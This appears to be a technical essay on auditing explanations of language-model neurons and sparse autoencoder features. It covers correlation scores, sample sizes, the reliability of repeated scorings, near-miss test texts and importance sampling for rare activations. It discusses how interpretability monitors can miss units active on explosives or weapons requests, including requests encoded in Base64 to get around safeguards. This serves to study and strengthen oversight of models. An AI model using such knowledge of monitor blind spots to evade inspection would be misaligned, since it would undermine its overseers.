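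Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the top excerpts. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and the OpenAI team wanted to know how well its method would work if somebody solved that problem. A top-and-random score comes closer to measuring this because it mostly tests the explanation on the unit's strongest responses. That makes sense for developing a labelling method, but an auditor still needs to find out whether the unit has a second meaning.

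Mixing the two kinds of excerpt can also produce a high score for an explanation that predicts none of the variation within either kind. In an invented example, a unit has the values 8, 10, 8, 10 in a top excerpt and 0, 2, 0, 2 in a random one. A simulator that predicts 1 throughout the top excerpt and 0 throughout the random one gets a correlation of 0.97, although it predicts no differences between tokens within either excerpt. The post with the dollar-sign example reports real cases of this. Some directions in a small model were highly active throughout passages full of numbers, and the explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was good enough to pick out those passages but explained none of the variation inside them. On the combined excerpts, sparse autoencoder features scored no higher on average than the model's own neuron-like directions. With top and random excerpts scored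 separately, the features scored higher on both.

Reporting the two scores separately takes no extra work and would prevent this illusion. But neither this nor a perfect measure of correlation would reveal the explosives. Leaving out one active text in 10,000 lowers the correlation by 0.00005, far less than the 0.001 drop that Oikarinen and colleagues counted as noticeable.

### How many texts would be enough

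An auditor can drop the score and simply count surprises, meaning texts on which the unit's activity contradicts the label. Suppose that surprises have a frequency of $p$ and that the auditor checks $n$ random texts. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

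To get the limit down to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million texts without a single surprise. (For very small $n$ the approximation is poor, and the first row of the table below uses the exact formula.)

Whether one in a million is good enough depends on how many queries a model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. The last column assumes one billion a day.

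| Random texts without a surprise | Upper limit on the frequency of surprises | Surprises per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The five random excerpts behind an OpenAI score therefore rule out very little, even if the explanation fits all of them perfectly. Even a perfect fit on three million texts could leave 1,000 texts a day that the explanation doesn't fit.

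An auditor who only cares about activity that the label doesn't cover can check the label against only the texts that activate the unit. The subject model still has to process all three million texts, but for a unit that is active on 1% of them, a person or another language model has to make only 30,000 comparisons. The same texts can be used for every unit in the network. An auditor who wants 95% confidence about all 131,000 features of a large sparse autoencoder at once needs about five times as many texts, because the 3 in the formula becomes roughly 15.

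The limit assumes that the checker never misses a surprise. If it misses half of them, the auditor needs twice as many texts. A more serious assumption is that the texts come from the same source as the queries the model will receive. Three million web pages would support a claim about web pages, but they are weak evidence of what people type into a chatbot, and even weaker evidence of what someone types when trying to get around its safeguards.

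Extrapolation might reduce the number of texts needed. For each query in a small evaluation set, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour, such as giving useful instructions for making chlorine gas. Even a query that produced no bad output is informative, because this probability can be measured when it is tiny. They then fit a line through the ten highest values, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

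A unit's activity is also a continuous number, so an auditor could try something similar with it. But the forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that extreme values continue the trend of moderately high ones. The second assumption is plausible when slightly better attempts at persuading a model work slightly better. If a unit responds to recipes and, for some unrelated reason, to explosives, its activity on recipes shows no trend that would predict its activity on explosives.

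### The argument from simplicity

Besides sampling, simplicity is a reason to believe a label. We can be fairly sure what an apostrophe detector does without testing it on three million apostrophes. If a short description fits a unit's activity on a wide range of text, the simplest account is that the unit computes what the description says, and it should then do the same on rare text. If it also responded to explosives, that would need a separate explanation. This is the best argument for extending a good label to inputs that nobody has tested. Researchers use the term enumerative safety for the hope of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it won't do anything dangerous. That hope depends on a similar argument, because the list couldn't offer such a guarantee if each label held only for the texts it was based on.

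*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a version of this argument for neurons that predict one particular next token. It argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently in every context, and its examples come from at least two kinds of text. It acknowledges that the consistency could still be an illusion if a neuron reaches its highest activity only in certain contexts.

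In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have had a short, convincing and wrong description of the neuron.

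Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. Both annotators saw a pattern in more than 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other, and partly to each collection covering only a small part of the language.

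These results are about an old model and a summary of whole sentences, and sparse autoencoders were partly a response to such problems. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the top sentences from different collections as having similar activation values, but the ranges of the top ten overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between collections, so some of the extra "meanings" may come from weaker responses than others. The experiment shows that a unit can look simple because the text used to study it is narrow, but not that a modern feature with a good label will change its meaning on unfamiliar text.

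Sparse autoencoder features give some support to both sides. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes, with weaker activity on similar punctuation. Even this simple feature isn't active on all apostrophes, and other features are active on the ones in "I'll" and "don't". The obvious label, "apostrophes", is a good approximation, but it leaves out the rule that the exceptions follow.

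A more basic reason for doubt underlies OpenAI's warning about unfamiliar text. The method describes what neurons do "without attempting to explain the mechanisms that produce that behavior", and many mechanisms can produce the same activity on ordinary text. A unit labelled "recipes" might respond to recipes, or to any step-by-step instructions for measuring, mixing and heating substances. These two descriptions agree on almost all ordinary text but disagree on instructions for making explosives. Both are short, so a preference for simple descriptions doesn't help much in choosing between them, and even if the unit has one simple function, it may not be the one on the label.

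A direction can respond to rare inputs without a mechanism dedicated to them. Its weighted sum uses numbers that many concepts share, so an unusual combination of concepts can make the sum large even though nothing in training favoured that response.

The argument is therefore most useful for units tied to particular tokens, where an auditor can list the plausible alternatives and check them. For a label about a topic or an intention, the argument gives a reason to examine other units first. More ordinary text would hardly help an auditor decide between "recipes" and "measuring, mixing and heating", because almost all of it fits both descriptions or neither. A few texts that fit only one of the descriptions would help more.

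## Checking whether a second scoring would agree

A large dictionary has too many features to examine one by one, so an auditor will probably sort them by score and examine those at the top, or discard those below a cut-off. This only works if the scores are repeatable. Both the explanation and its score depend on a small sample of text. If another sample would have put different features at the top, the auditor's selection would be little better than random.

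In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested how repeatable the scores are. They took sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion. Each experiment used up to about 250 randomly chosen features and changed one part of the procedure:

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (mixed text, also used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
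| Draw | Five random selections of 10 excerpts from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | The original explanation and three rewordings |

The scoring methods were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the highest-rated passages are the ones that activate the feature most. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Changing the corpus, draw or explainer produces a new explanation as well as a new score. The paraphrases are scored on the same text, so only their wording differs.

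### The intraclass correlation

The main measure in the study is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the units' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for one unit. If the standard deviations are 0.1 between units and 0.2 within a unit, the ICC is $0.01/(0.01+0.04) = 0.2$. An ICC of 1 means each unit's score stays the same every time it is scored, and an ICC of 0 means a unit's score doesn't help predict its next one. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of at least 0.75 is good.

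The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

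Paraphrasing hardly affects simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have inflated these results, but when GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. New draws reduce agreement much more, and simulation and purity scores show no reliability across them. Detection is the most stable method overall, but its reliability is still poor across draws and corpora. Fuzzing is the most reliable method across draws, but its scores change with the wording, so they can't be measuring only what an explanation means.

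The rankings are just as unstable. By chance, two sets of ten from about 240 features would share less than half a feature on average. The top ten features by simulation score on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another 0.8 times as much as chance would predict for Pythia-160M, and 1.0 times as much for Apertus-8B. For detection, the figures were 2.1 and 1.0. Across paraphrases, however, the top tens for detection on Pythia-160M shared about nine features.

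Averages over many features hide most of this variation. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across the four corpora. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times with a method like detection. The mean was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. A stable mean is useful for comparing whole dictionaries, but it doesn't make any single feature's score reliable. Explanations from different draws were very similar even when their scores were not, so comparing the explanations doesn't reveal which scores are unreliable either.

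### Why the draws disagree

Even the mean simulation score changed between draws. It was 0.52 on the third draw and −0.12 on the fifth for Pythia-160M, and 0.46 and −0.13 on the same draws for Apertus-8B. The five draws rank in the same order by mean score for both models. Chance can't explain gaps this large in averages over so many features, so something must have affected most features at once. One possibility is that each draw took excerpts from the same positions in every feature's list.

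Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that the simplest version of the ICC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, is misleading when whole scorings shift up or down together. Suppose three units score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 the first time and 0.3, 0.0 and −0.3 the second time. Their order and the gaps between them are the same, but this ICC is 0. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shift from the simulation results gives an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B, both still very poor. A common shift also can't change which features are in the top ten, so it doesn't explain why the top tens overlapped so little.

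A simpler reason for the disagreement is that each score is based on very little text. Detection used at most ten active and ten inactive passages per feature. With all twenty, changing one judgement moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the features' scores within a draw. In the published simulation prompt, the simulator is instructed to give one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation presumably uses far fewer values than the 640 used for an OpenAI score.

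The scores were also low, with fuzzing averaging about 0.55 on Pythia-160M and 0.52 on Apertus-8B. These averages are barely better than guessing and far below Chen's average for GPT-2 small. Features that all score close to guessing are hard to rank, and a set-up that separates them better might be more repeatable. Van der Ben and colleagues tested one scorer and one layer in each of two fairly small models, and they don't claim that their results hold for other scorers, layers or autoencoders. The choice of scorer may affect rankings less than score levels. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

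The study also doesn't test whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they measure how well an explanation fits. The label "recipes" could get an excellent score on every draw, because the 100 excerpts the draws come from would probably include none about explosives.

### When a different corpus gives a different score

A low ICC across corpora may reflect specialised units rather than a fault in the scoring. For example, a unit that responds to legal language might score well on court documents and badly on source code.

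Feature 7223 of the Pythia-160M autoencoder shows why a second corpus is useful. The explainer described it as "specific bacterial species" in the context of infection when the excerpts came from the Pile, and as computer viruses when they came from GitHub. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so each description fit its own corpus well. The feature may represent infection broadly. An auditor who used only the Pile to look for units related to malware would have missed it.

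Specialisation can't explain all of the instability, because Van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable scores between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of excerpts, which adds sampling noise. To separate specialisation from this noise, an auditor needs several draws from each corpus. A unit that scores around 0.8 on every draw of web text and around 0.3 on every draw of code is probably specialised, while one that varies between 0.3 and 0.8 in both corpora has a noisy score.

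Agreement between scorings is hardest to check for units that rarely activate. In the Pile sample of 10,000 short excerpts, 258 of the Pythia-160M features had at least one activating excerpt, but only 143 had the ten that the procedure calls for. If a unit has only three activating excerpts, an auditor can hardly draw a different set for a second scoring.

### Noise in human ratings

People could replace the language model as the judge, but their ratings are noisy too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the images that contained what an explanation of an image model's neuron described. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of the answers were wrong. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a worker with this error rate will wrongly mark about 130 of the other 999.

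Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the cost of accurate ratings. They mostly showed workers images that strongly activated the neuron and that an image model that takes little compute scored as likely to contain the concept, rather than random images. They then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels for similar accuracy.

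They also combined the answers with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If a concept has a prior probability $\pi$ of being in an image, each worker errs with probability $\eta$, and all $m$ workers answer yes, the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)^m\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^m\,\pi + \eta^m\,(1-\pi)} .$$

With a prior of $\pi = 0.01$ and a rater error rate of $\eta = 0.13$, the probability that the true answer is yes is 6% after one yes, 31% after two and 75% after three. A majority vote would treat all three cases as certain. The method needed about a fifth as many ratings, but only when the image model supplied a separate prior for each image, so the results partly reflected that model's judgment. With the same prior for every image, the method did little better than a majority vote.

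The main study used two workers per image and 90 images per neuron, at $0.72 per explanation. The expected error in the correlation was about 12% of its true value, or 16% without the image model's priors. An auditor should expect a larger error for text about weapons or deception. The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but a borderline request could mislead both in the same way.

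Experts may agree more often. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently rated how plausible the explanations of 40 sparse autoencoder features were. Their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 92.5% of the features. They agreed on only 70% when classifying how a feature's input and output descriptions were related. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier. Two experts can also agree that an explanation is plausible and both be wrong, as the BERT neurons showed.

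### Running the check

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend starting with repeated draws, because they are the cheapest check and often reveal the most instability. They used five but don't set a minimum. Averaging over draws helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho} .$$

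For detection on Pythia-160M, where $\rho$ is 0.18, five draws would give 0.52 and 14 would give 0.75. On Apertus-8B, where $\rho$ is 0.07, even 14 draws would give only 0.52. A reasonable plan for an audit is:

1. Choose the scoring method, the scorer and the cut-off before looking at any scores.
2. Use two corpora, one similar to the autoencoder's training text and one similar to what users will send the model.
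3. Have two explainers from different developers write an explanation from each corpus.
4. Keep each explanation fixed and score it on five fresh draws from its corpus. If the explanation changed too, the auditor couldn't tell whether the label or the scoring text had caused a different score.
5. Add draws for units whose average is close to the cut-off.

The first four steps require 20 scorings per unit. At EleutherAI's 2024 price for detection and fuzzing, that would cost about $330 for a dictionary of 131,000 features, plus the cost of writing the explanations.

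In their reporting checklist, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus (name, size and subject matter), the number of activating examples and how they selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or a top-ten overlap of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. An auditor should also name the scorer, since Chen's results show that the choice of scorer changes the level of the scores. For any unit that affects the audit's conclusion, the auditor should list every score.

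An auditor should set aside the simulation score for feature 2208 of the Pythia-160M autoencoder. The feature's explanations were nearly identical on all five draws, and the first, second and fourth all read "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions".

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation score of feature 2208 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
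| Mean of all features | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the auditor would keep this feature on two draws and discard it on three. Its score was within 0.1 of the mean on every draw except the second, so most of the variation in its score had little to do with this feature in particular. The detection score was 0.65 on all five draws, which is repeatable but means that about 13 of 20 judgements were correct. The explanation may still be right, and the auditor could learn more by running the model on algebra than by scoring the feature again.

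## Testing the explanation on safety-relevant inputs

If one text in a million contains instructions for making explosives, an auditor would need about 100 million random texts to find 100 that do. Writing 100 such texts is much quicker, especially with a language model that doesn't refuse to help. The auditor can then run the subject model on them and see how often the unit is active.

This measures the explanation's precision. To measure its recall, the auditor runs the model over a large corpus, collects passages on which the unit is active, and checks how many fit the explanation.

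An auditor can measure precision on texts written for the test, even if texts that fit the explanation are rare in the corpus. Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding passages that activate the unit, and a search can find only what the corpus contains. The auditor is more likely to find them in a corpus of relevant material, such as prompts from earlier attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also helps to collect passages from the unit's whole range of activity, as EleutherAI does in detection scoring by drawing examples from ten bands, from the weakest activations to the strongest. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning, so a single recall figure can hide a large difference between bands.

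### Errors in OpenAI's best explanations

Huang and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 on their 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, and for a sentence containing each one. For recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

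Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that fit their explanations, and half of the texts that activated them didn't fit. F1, which combines the two, was 0.56 and had almost no correlation with the simulation score. Randomly chosen neurons had an F1 of zero with the same explanations, so the explanations were still far better than nothing. Precision was 0.78 for explanations about form, such as spelling, and 0.62 for the rest, which would include most labels that matter in a safety audit.

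One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It was inactive on some mentions of days, none of which followed the word "on". It was also consistently active on names like "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Both errors make sense if the neuron responds to a phrase pattern shared by "on Wednesday" and "on Facebook", but it would be hard to guess this from the explanation.

Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the adjective, such as "minor turning point" and "major turning point". The neuron's activity was distributed similarly on both versions, which suggests that it responds to the size of a change, whether minor or major. Among 100 explanations with Type II errors, at least six had this problem with opposites. This would be serious in an audit, because a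 unit labelled "dishonest statements" might be just as active on honest ones.

In most of the other cases, the neuron was active on texts that shared a theme unrelated to the explanation. An auditor should worry most about this pattern when a label looks harmless.

Combining 16 neurons with similar explanations, using a fitted weight for each, raised the average F1 to 0.73. But 16 random neurons with fitted weights reached 0.69, so most of that performance came from the fitting rather than the explanations.

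### Near-misses

The sentences about major turning points are near-misses, meaning texts that resemble the concept but shouldn't activate the unit if the explanation is right. They are more informative than random text. A paragraph about gardening differs from a weapons request in almost every respect, so a unit's inactivity on it doesn't reveal which difference matters. A good near-miss keeps most of the similarities and removes one essential element. For the label "requests for weapons information", an auditor could start with texts like these:

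| Near-miss | What it shares with a weapons request | What the unit may respond to if it is active |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum's rifle collection reopens in May." | The subject | Any mention of weapons |
| "Patience is a negotiator's secret weapon." | The word "weapon" | The word, whatever it means |
| "How do I make candles at home?" | The form of the request | Any request for instructions |
| "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" | The harmful purpose | Any request that could do harm |

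If the unit is active on the candle question, the auditor has found a Type II error and has a better hypothesis to test next. The table omits texts that fit the label in an unusual way, such as a weapons request written in Welsh or spread over several messages. For a unit that serves as an alarm, these texts matter more than the near-misses.

Language models may need help writing near-misses. EleutherAI reported in July 2024 that models weren't good at consistently producing negations or text that almost contains a concept. Today's models are much stronger, so this may no longer hold, but an auditor should check a sample of the texts before relying on them.

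Near-misses can also come from the dictionary itself, because features with similar directions often have related meanings. EleutherAI used texts that activate a feature's nearest neighbours to test whether its explanation was too broad. For a "weapons" feature, the neighbours might include features for gun laws or military history. If the "weapons" feature is inactive on their texts but its label fits them equally well, the label is too broad. Two neighbouring features can be active on the same text, a problem EleutherAI hadn't fully dealt with, so the auditor has to measure the feature's activity on every borrowed text instead of assuming that it is inactive.

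Another EleutherAI test checks whether a feature needs context by placing a token that activates it among 19 random tokens and measuring how often the feature is still active. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in earlier layers passed this test, so they respond to particular tokens whatever surrounds them. If a feature labelled "requests for weapons information" is still active on "rifle" among random tokens, it isn't detecting requests.

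EleutherAI also tried the simpler test of having a model write ten texts to fit each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts didn't activate the feature. EleutherAI wasn't sure whether the model had written poor texts or the explanations had left out necessary context. The test can also give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. If the feature that needs "don't" or "won't" before "stop" is labeled "the word 'stop'", the label gets a perfect score when the model happens to write "don't stop" in all ten texts. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing the kinds of text to cover before asking for examples of each.

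### Features that miss texts like their own examples

When a unit is inactive on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or it may be as good as any label could be and the unit may not respond reliably to its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without using their labels. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

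This name treats the feature as a detector. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the measure is precision, with the example passages standing in for an explanation. It shows how precise an explanation could be if it described the examples perfectly and nothing else. Real labels are less precise. In Tian and colleagues' early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

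The main experiment used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among the features studied, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. This score measures how well a language model can use a feature's explanation to pick out text that activates the feature. Most of the 1,347 were also sensitive, but 82 of them, about one in 16, were active on half or fewer of the new passages that resembled their own examples, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

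Ten passages per feature is a small sample. A feature that is active on 80% of similar texts has a 3% chance of being active on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may have had such low counts by chance. The same feature would have less than a 0.01% chance of being active on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23. Eight features were inactive on all ten passages. For three of these, Tian and colleagues suspect that the passages put the relevant words at the start, without the preceding text the feature may need.

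To check whether the new passages resembled the examples, raters compared 102 texts with example passages from high-scoring features, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature to be "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. At least one of the paper's authors was among the raters, but the raters also judged every text written for a different feature to be unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't simply being generous.

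A larger dictionary may give an auditor a separate feature for nerve gas where a smaller one has only "weapons", but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often the features activate. It also appeared in a second collection covering seven types of sparse autoencoder, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption is one likely cause, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of a general one.

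These figures describe only common features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens (about 15,600 passages). A feature active on one passage in a million would average 0.016 examples in a sample of that size. They also excluded features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their activating examples, which may have favoured simple features. Of the 10,000 features they drew, 2,061 passed both filters.

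The method is also meant to produce passages that vary as much as the examples do and no more. This makes it a fair test of the feature, but an auditor who wants to know whether a "harmful requests" feature is active on a request written in verse has to ask specifically for passages in verse.

### Testing explanations in brain scanners

Neuroscientists have explained voxels, written texts to fit the explanations and measured the voxels' responses again. A voxel is a small cube of brain tissue whose activity a scanner records as one number every two seconds. Explaining a voxel is much the same problem as explaining a component of an artificial neural network.

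Singh and colleagues used SASC to explain 1,500 voxels in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. SASC needs a function that it can run on any phrase, so they first fitted a model for each voxel that predicts its response from a language model's activations. With these fitted models, the explanations had an average SASC score of $1.27\sigma_f$. On brain recordings from other stories, however, the similarity between an explanation and the words the person heard had a rank correlation of 0.033 with the voxel's response, which is tiny but clearly above zero. Singh and colleagues point out that the test used only three stories, so a concise explanation such as "food preparation" might match very few of the phrases in them.

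In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by using new stories. They chose 17 voxels in each of three people, and GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation of a different voxel. The same people then read the stories in the scanner. If an explanation was right, its voxel should have responded more during the paragraph written for it than during the others.

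This happened for 41 of the 51 voxels, compared with about 25 if the explanations were worthless. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations. Brain recordings are noisy, and Antonello and colleagues estimate that even a perfect test would have produced an increase of only 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. An explanation can therefore have almost no predictive value on ordinary stories and still correctly identify something that activates the voxel.

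The 51 voxels weren't typical, because Antonello and colleagues selected them partly for their stability scores, which measure how well two fitted models based on different language models agree. Voxels with higher stability scores also responded more strongly to their paragraphs. It made no clear difference how closely a paragraph matched its explanation, as judged by a language model. The failures therefore seem to have come mostly from the fitted models and not from how the paragraphs were written. An auditor of a language model can avoid this source of error by measuring the unit's activity directly. A stable explanation didn't guarantee a response, though. In a search for new specialised regions in the prefrontal cortex, 47 of 73 candidates with stable explanations responded significantly in one person, but only 21 of 128 did in another.

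The most useful experiment for an auditor concerned three brain regions that all respond to places. Paragraphs written from each region's own explanation activated all three regions. Antonello and colleagues then looked for explanations that would activate only one region, and they had GPT-4 leave the other regions' subjects out of the text. One paragraph, for example, mentioned location names but no directions, although the two usually occur together. This worked for two of the regions, which responded selectively to "location names" and, oddly, "unappetizing foods". The third explanation, "spatial positioning & directions", still activated all three regions. Ordinary text would probably not have revealed these differences, because it rarely separates these subjects.

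Even a successful test doesn't establish that a voxel responds to all X or only to X. One voxel with the explanation "birthdays" responded more to the paragraph written about birthdays, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that the brain has an area for birthdays and think social gatherings are a more plausible subject. When they tested two different explanations for the same voxel, in most cases only one worked. For many voxels, a model based on a single yes-or-no question about the text predicted the response much worse than the full model did. A voxel can evidently also respond to things that the test paragraphs don't cover.

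### Inputs that nobody thinks of

Auditors can only write the kinds of test text they think of. If a unit labelled "weapons requests" is active on all 100 weapons requests that an auditor writes as fiction, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the unit misses fewer than about 3% of similar requests. But an auditor who didn't think to test requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, still doesn't know how often the unit misses those.

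This is a bigger problem for harmless labels than for alarming ones. An auditor checking an alarming label is looking for unusual ways of expressing a known subject and can work through a list of them, but an error in a harmless label could involve any subject. A careful auditor might test a "recipes" unit on explosives, because both involve mixing and heating, but would find it much harder to think of testing a "days of the week" neuron on the names of internet companies. Huang and colleagues discovered that error by collecting texts that activated the neuron, which only works if the corpus contains such texts.

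A failed search is some evidence that there is nothing to find. Antonello and colleagues argue this about five language regions of the brain that many neuroscientists think are functionally alike. They tried to write text that would activate one region and not the others, and couldn't. They count this as evidence that the regions are alike, provided that the method would probably have found a difference if there was one. An auditor could check this condition by building an artificial unit with a known second meaning, for example by adding the activity of a rare feature to that of a common one. If a colleague who doesn't know the second meaning can't find it, the same colleague's failure to find a problem with a real unit is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

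A computer could search for the activating texts instead. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation is a natural way to find rare behaviours, but optimising text can go wrong. On Singh and colleagues' artificial modules, explanations based on inputs optimised to activate the module were right for only 9% of the modules, compared with 88% for SASC. Antonello and colleagues tried to make a language model write text that would activate particular brain regions by steering its internal activations, but steering too strongly often made the model repeat a single token. When they used fitted models to predict the brain's response, the resulting stories did worse than stories written from explanations.

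Some researchers, including Wu and Hilton (2024), try to estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary answers have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. The researchers therefore alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the difference. This technique, called importance sampling, lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

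The technique doesn't apply directly to units. A model can answer the same query differently each time, but a unit's activity on a given text is fixed, so the only uncertainty is about which texts users will send. An auditor could adapt the method by having a language model play the user. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that this model writes text $x$ normally, and $q(x)$ the probability after somebody has altered it to write more texts that activate the unit. The frequency of surprises, meaning texts on which the unit is active although the label doesn't fit, is then

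$$P(\text{surprise}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a surprise}]\right].$$

The auditor samples texts from the altered model and counts each surprise with weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose that the normal model writes about explosives in one of every million texts, that the altered model does so in half of its texts, and that each of these texts has a weight of 0.000002. If 250 of 500 samples are about explosives and activate the "recipes" unit, the estimate is $250 \times 0.000002 / 500$, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of texts to estimate this rate.

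This only works if the altered model produces enough of every kind of text on which the unit behaves unexpectedly. If the unit also responds to forged prescriptions but the altered model never writes any, the estimate omits them and looks no less precise. Instead of thinking of the right texts, the auditor now has to build a model that writes them. The estimate also describes a simulated user's texts, and a model that imitates ordinary users may poorly predict what someone trying to get around safeguards would write.

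A more gradual approach is subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities. *Estimation of small failure probabilities in high dimensions by subset simulation*, a paper on the technique, is among the references of *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). The idea is to split a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. For a unit's activity $a$ and rising thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3$,

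$$P(a>\tau_3) = P(a>\tau_1)\; P(a>\tau_2 \mid a>\tau_1)\; P(a>\tau_3 \mid a>\tau_2).$$

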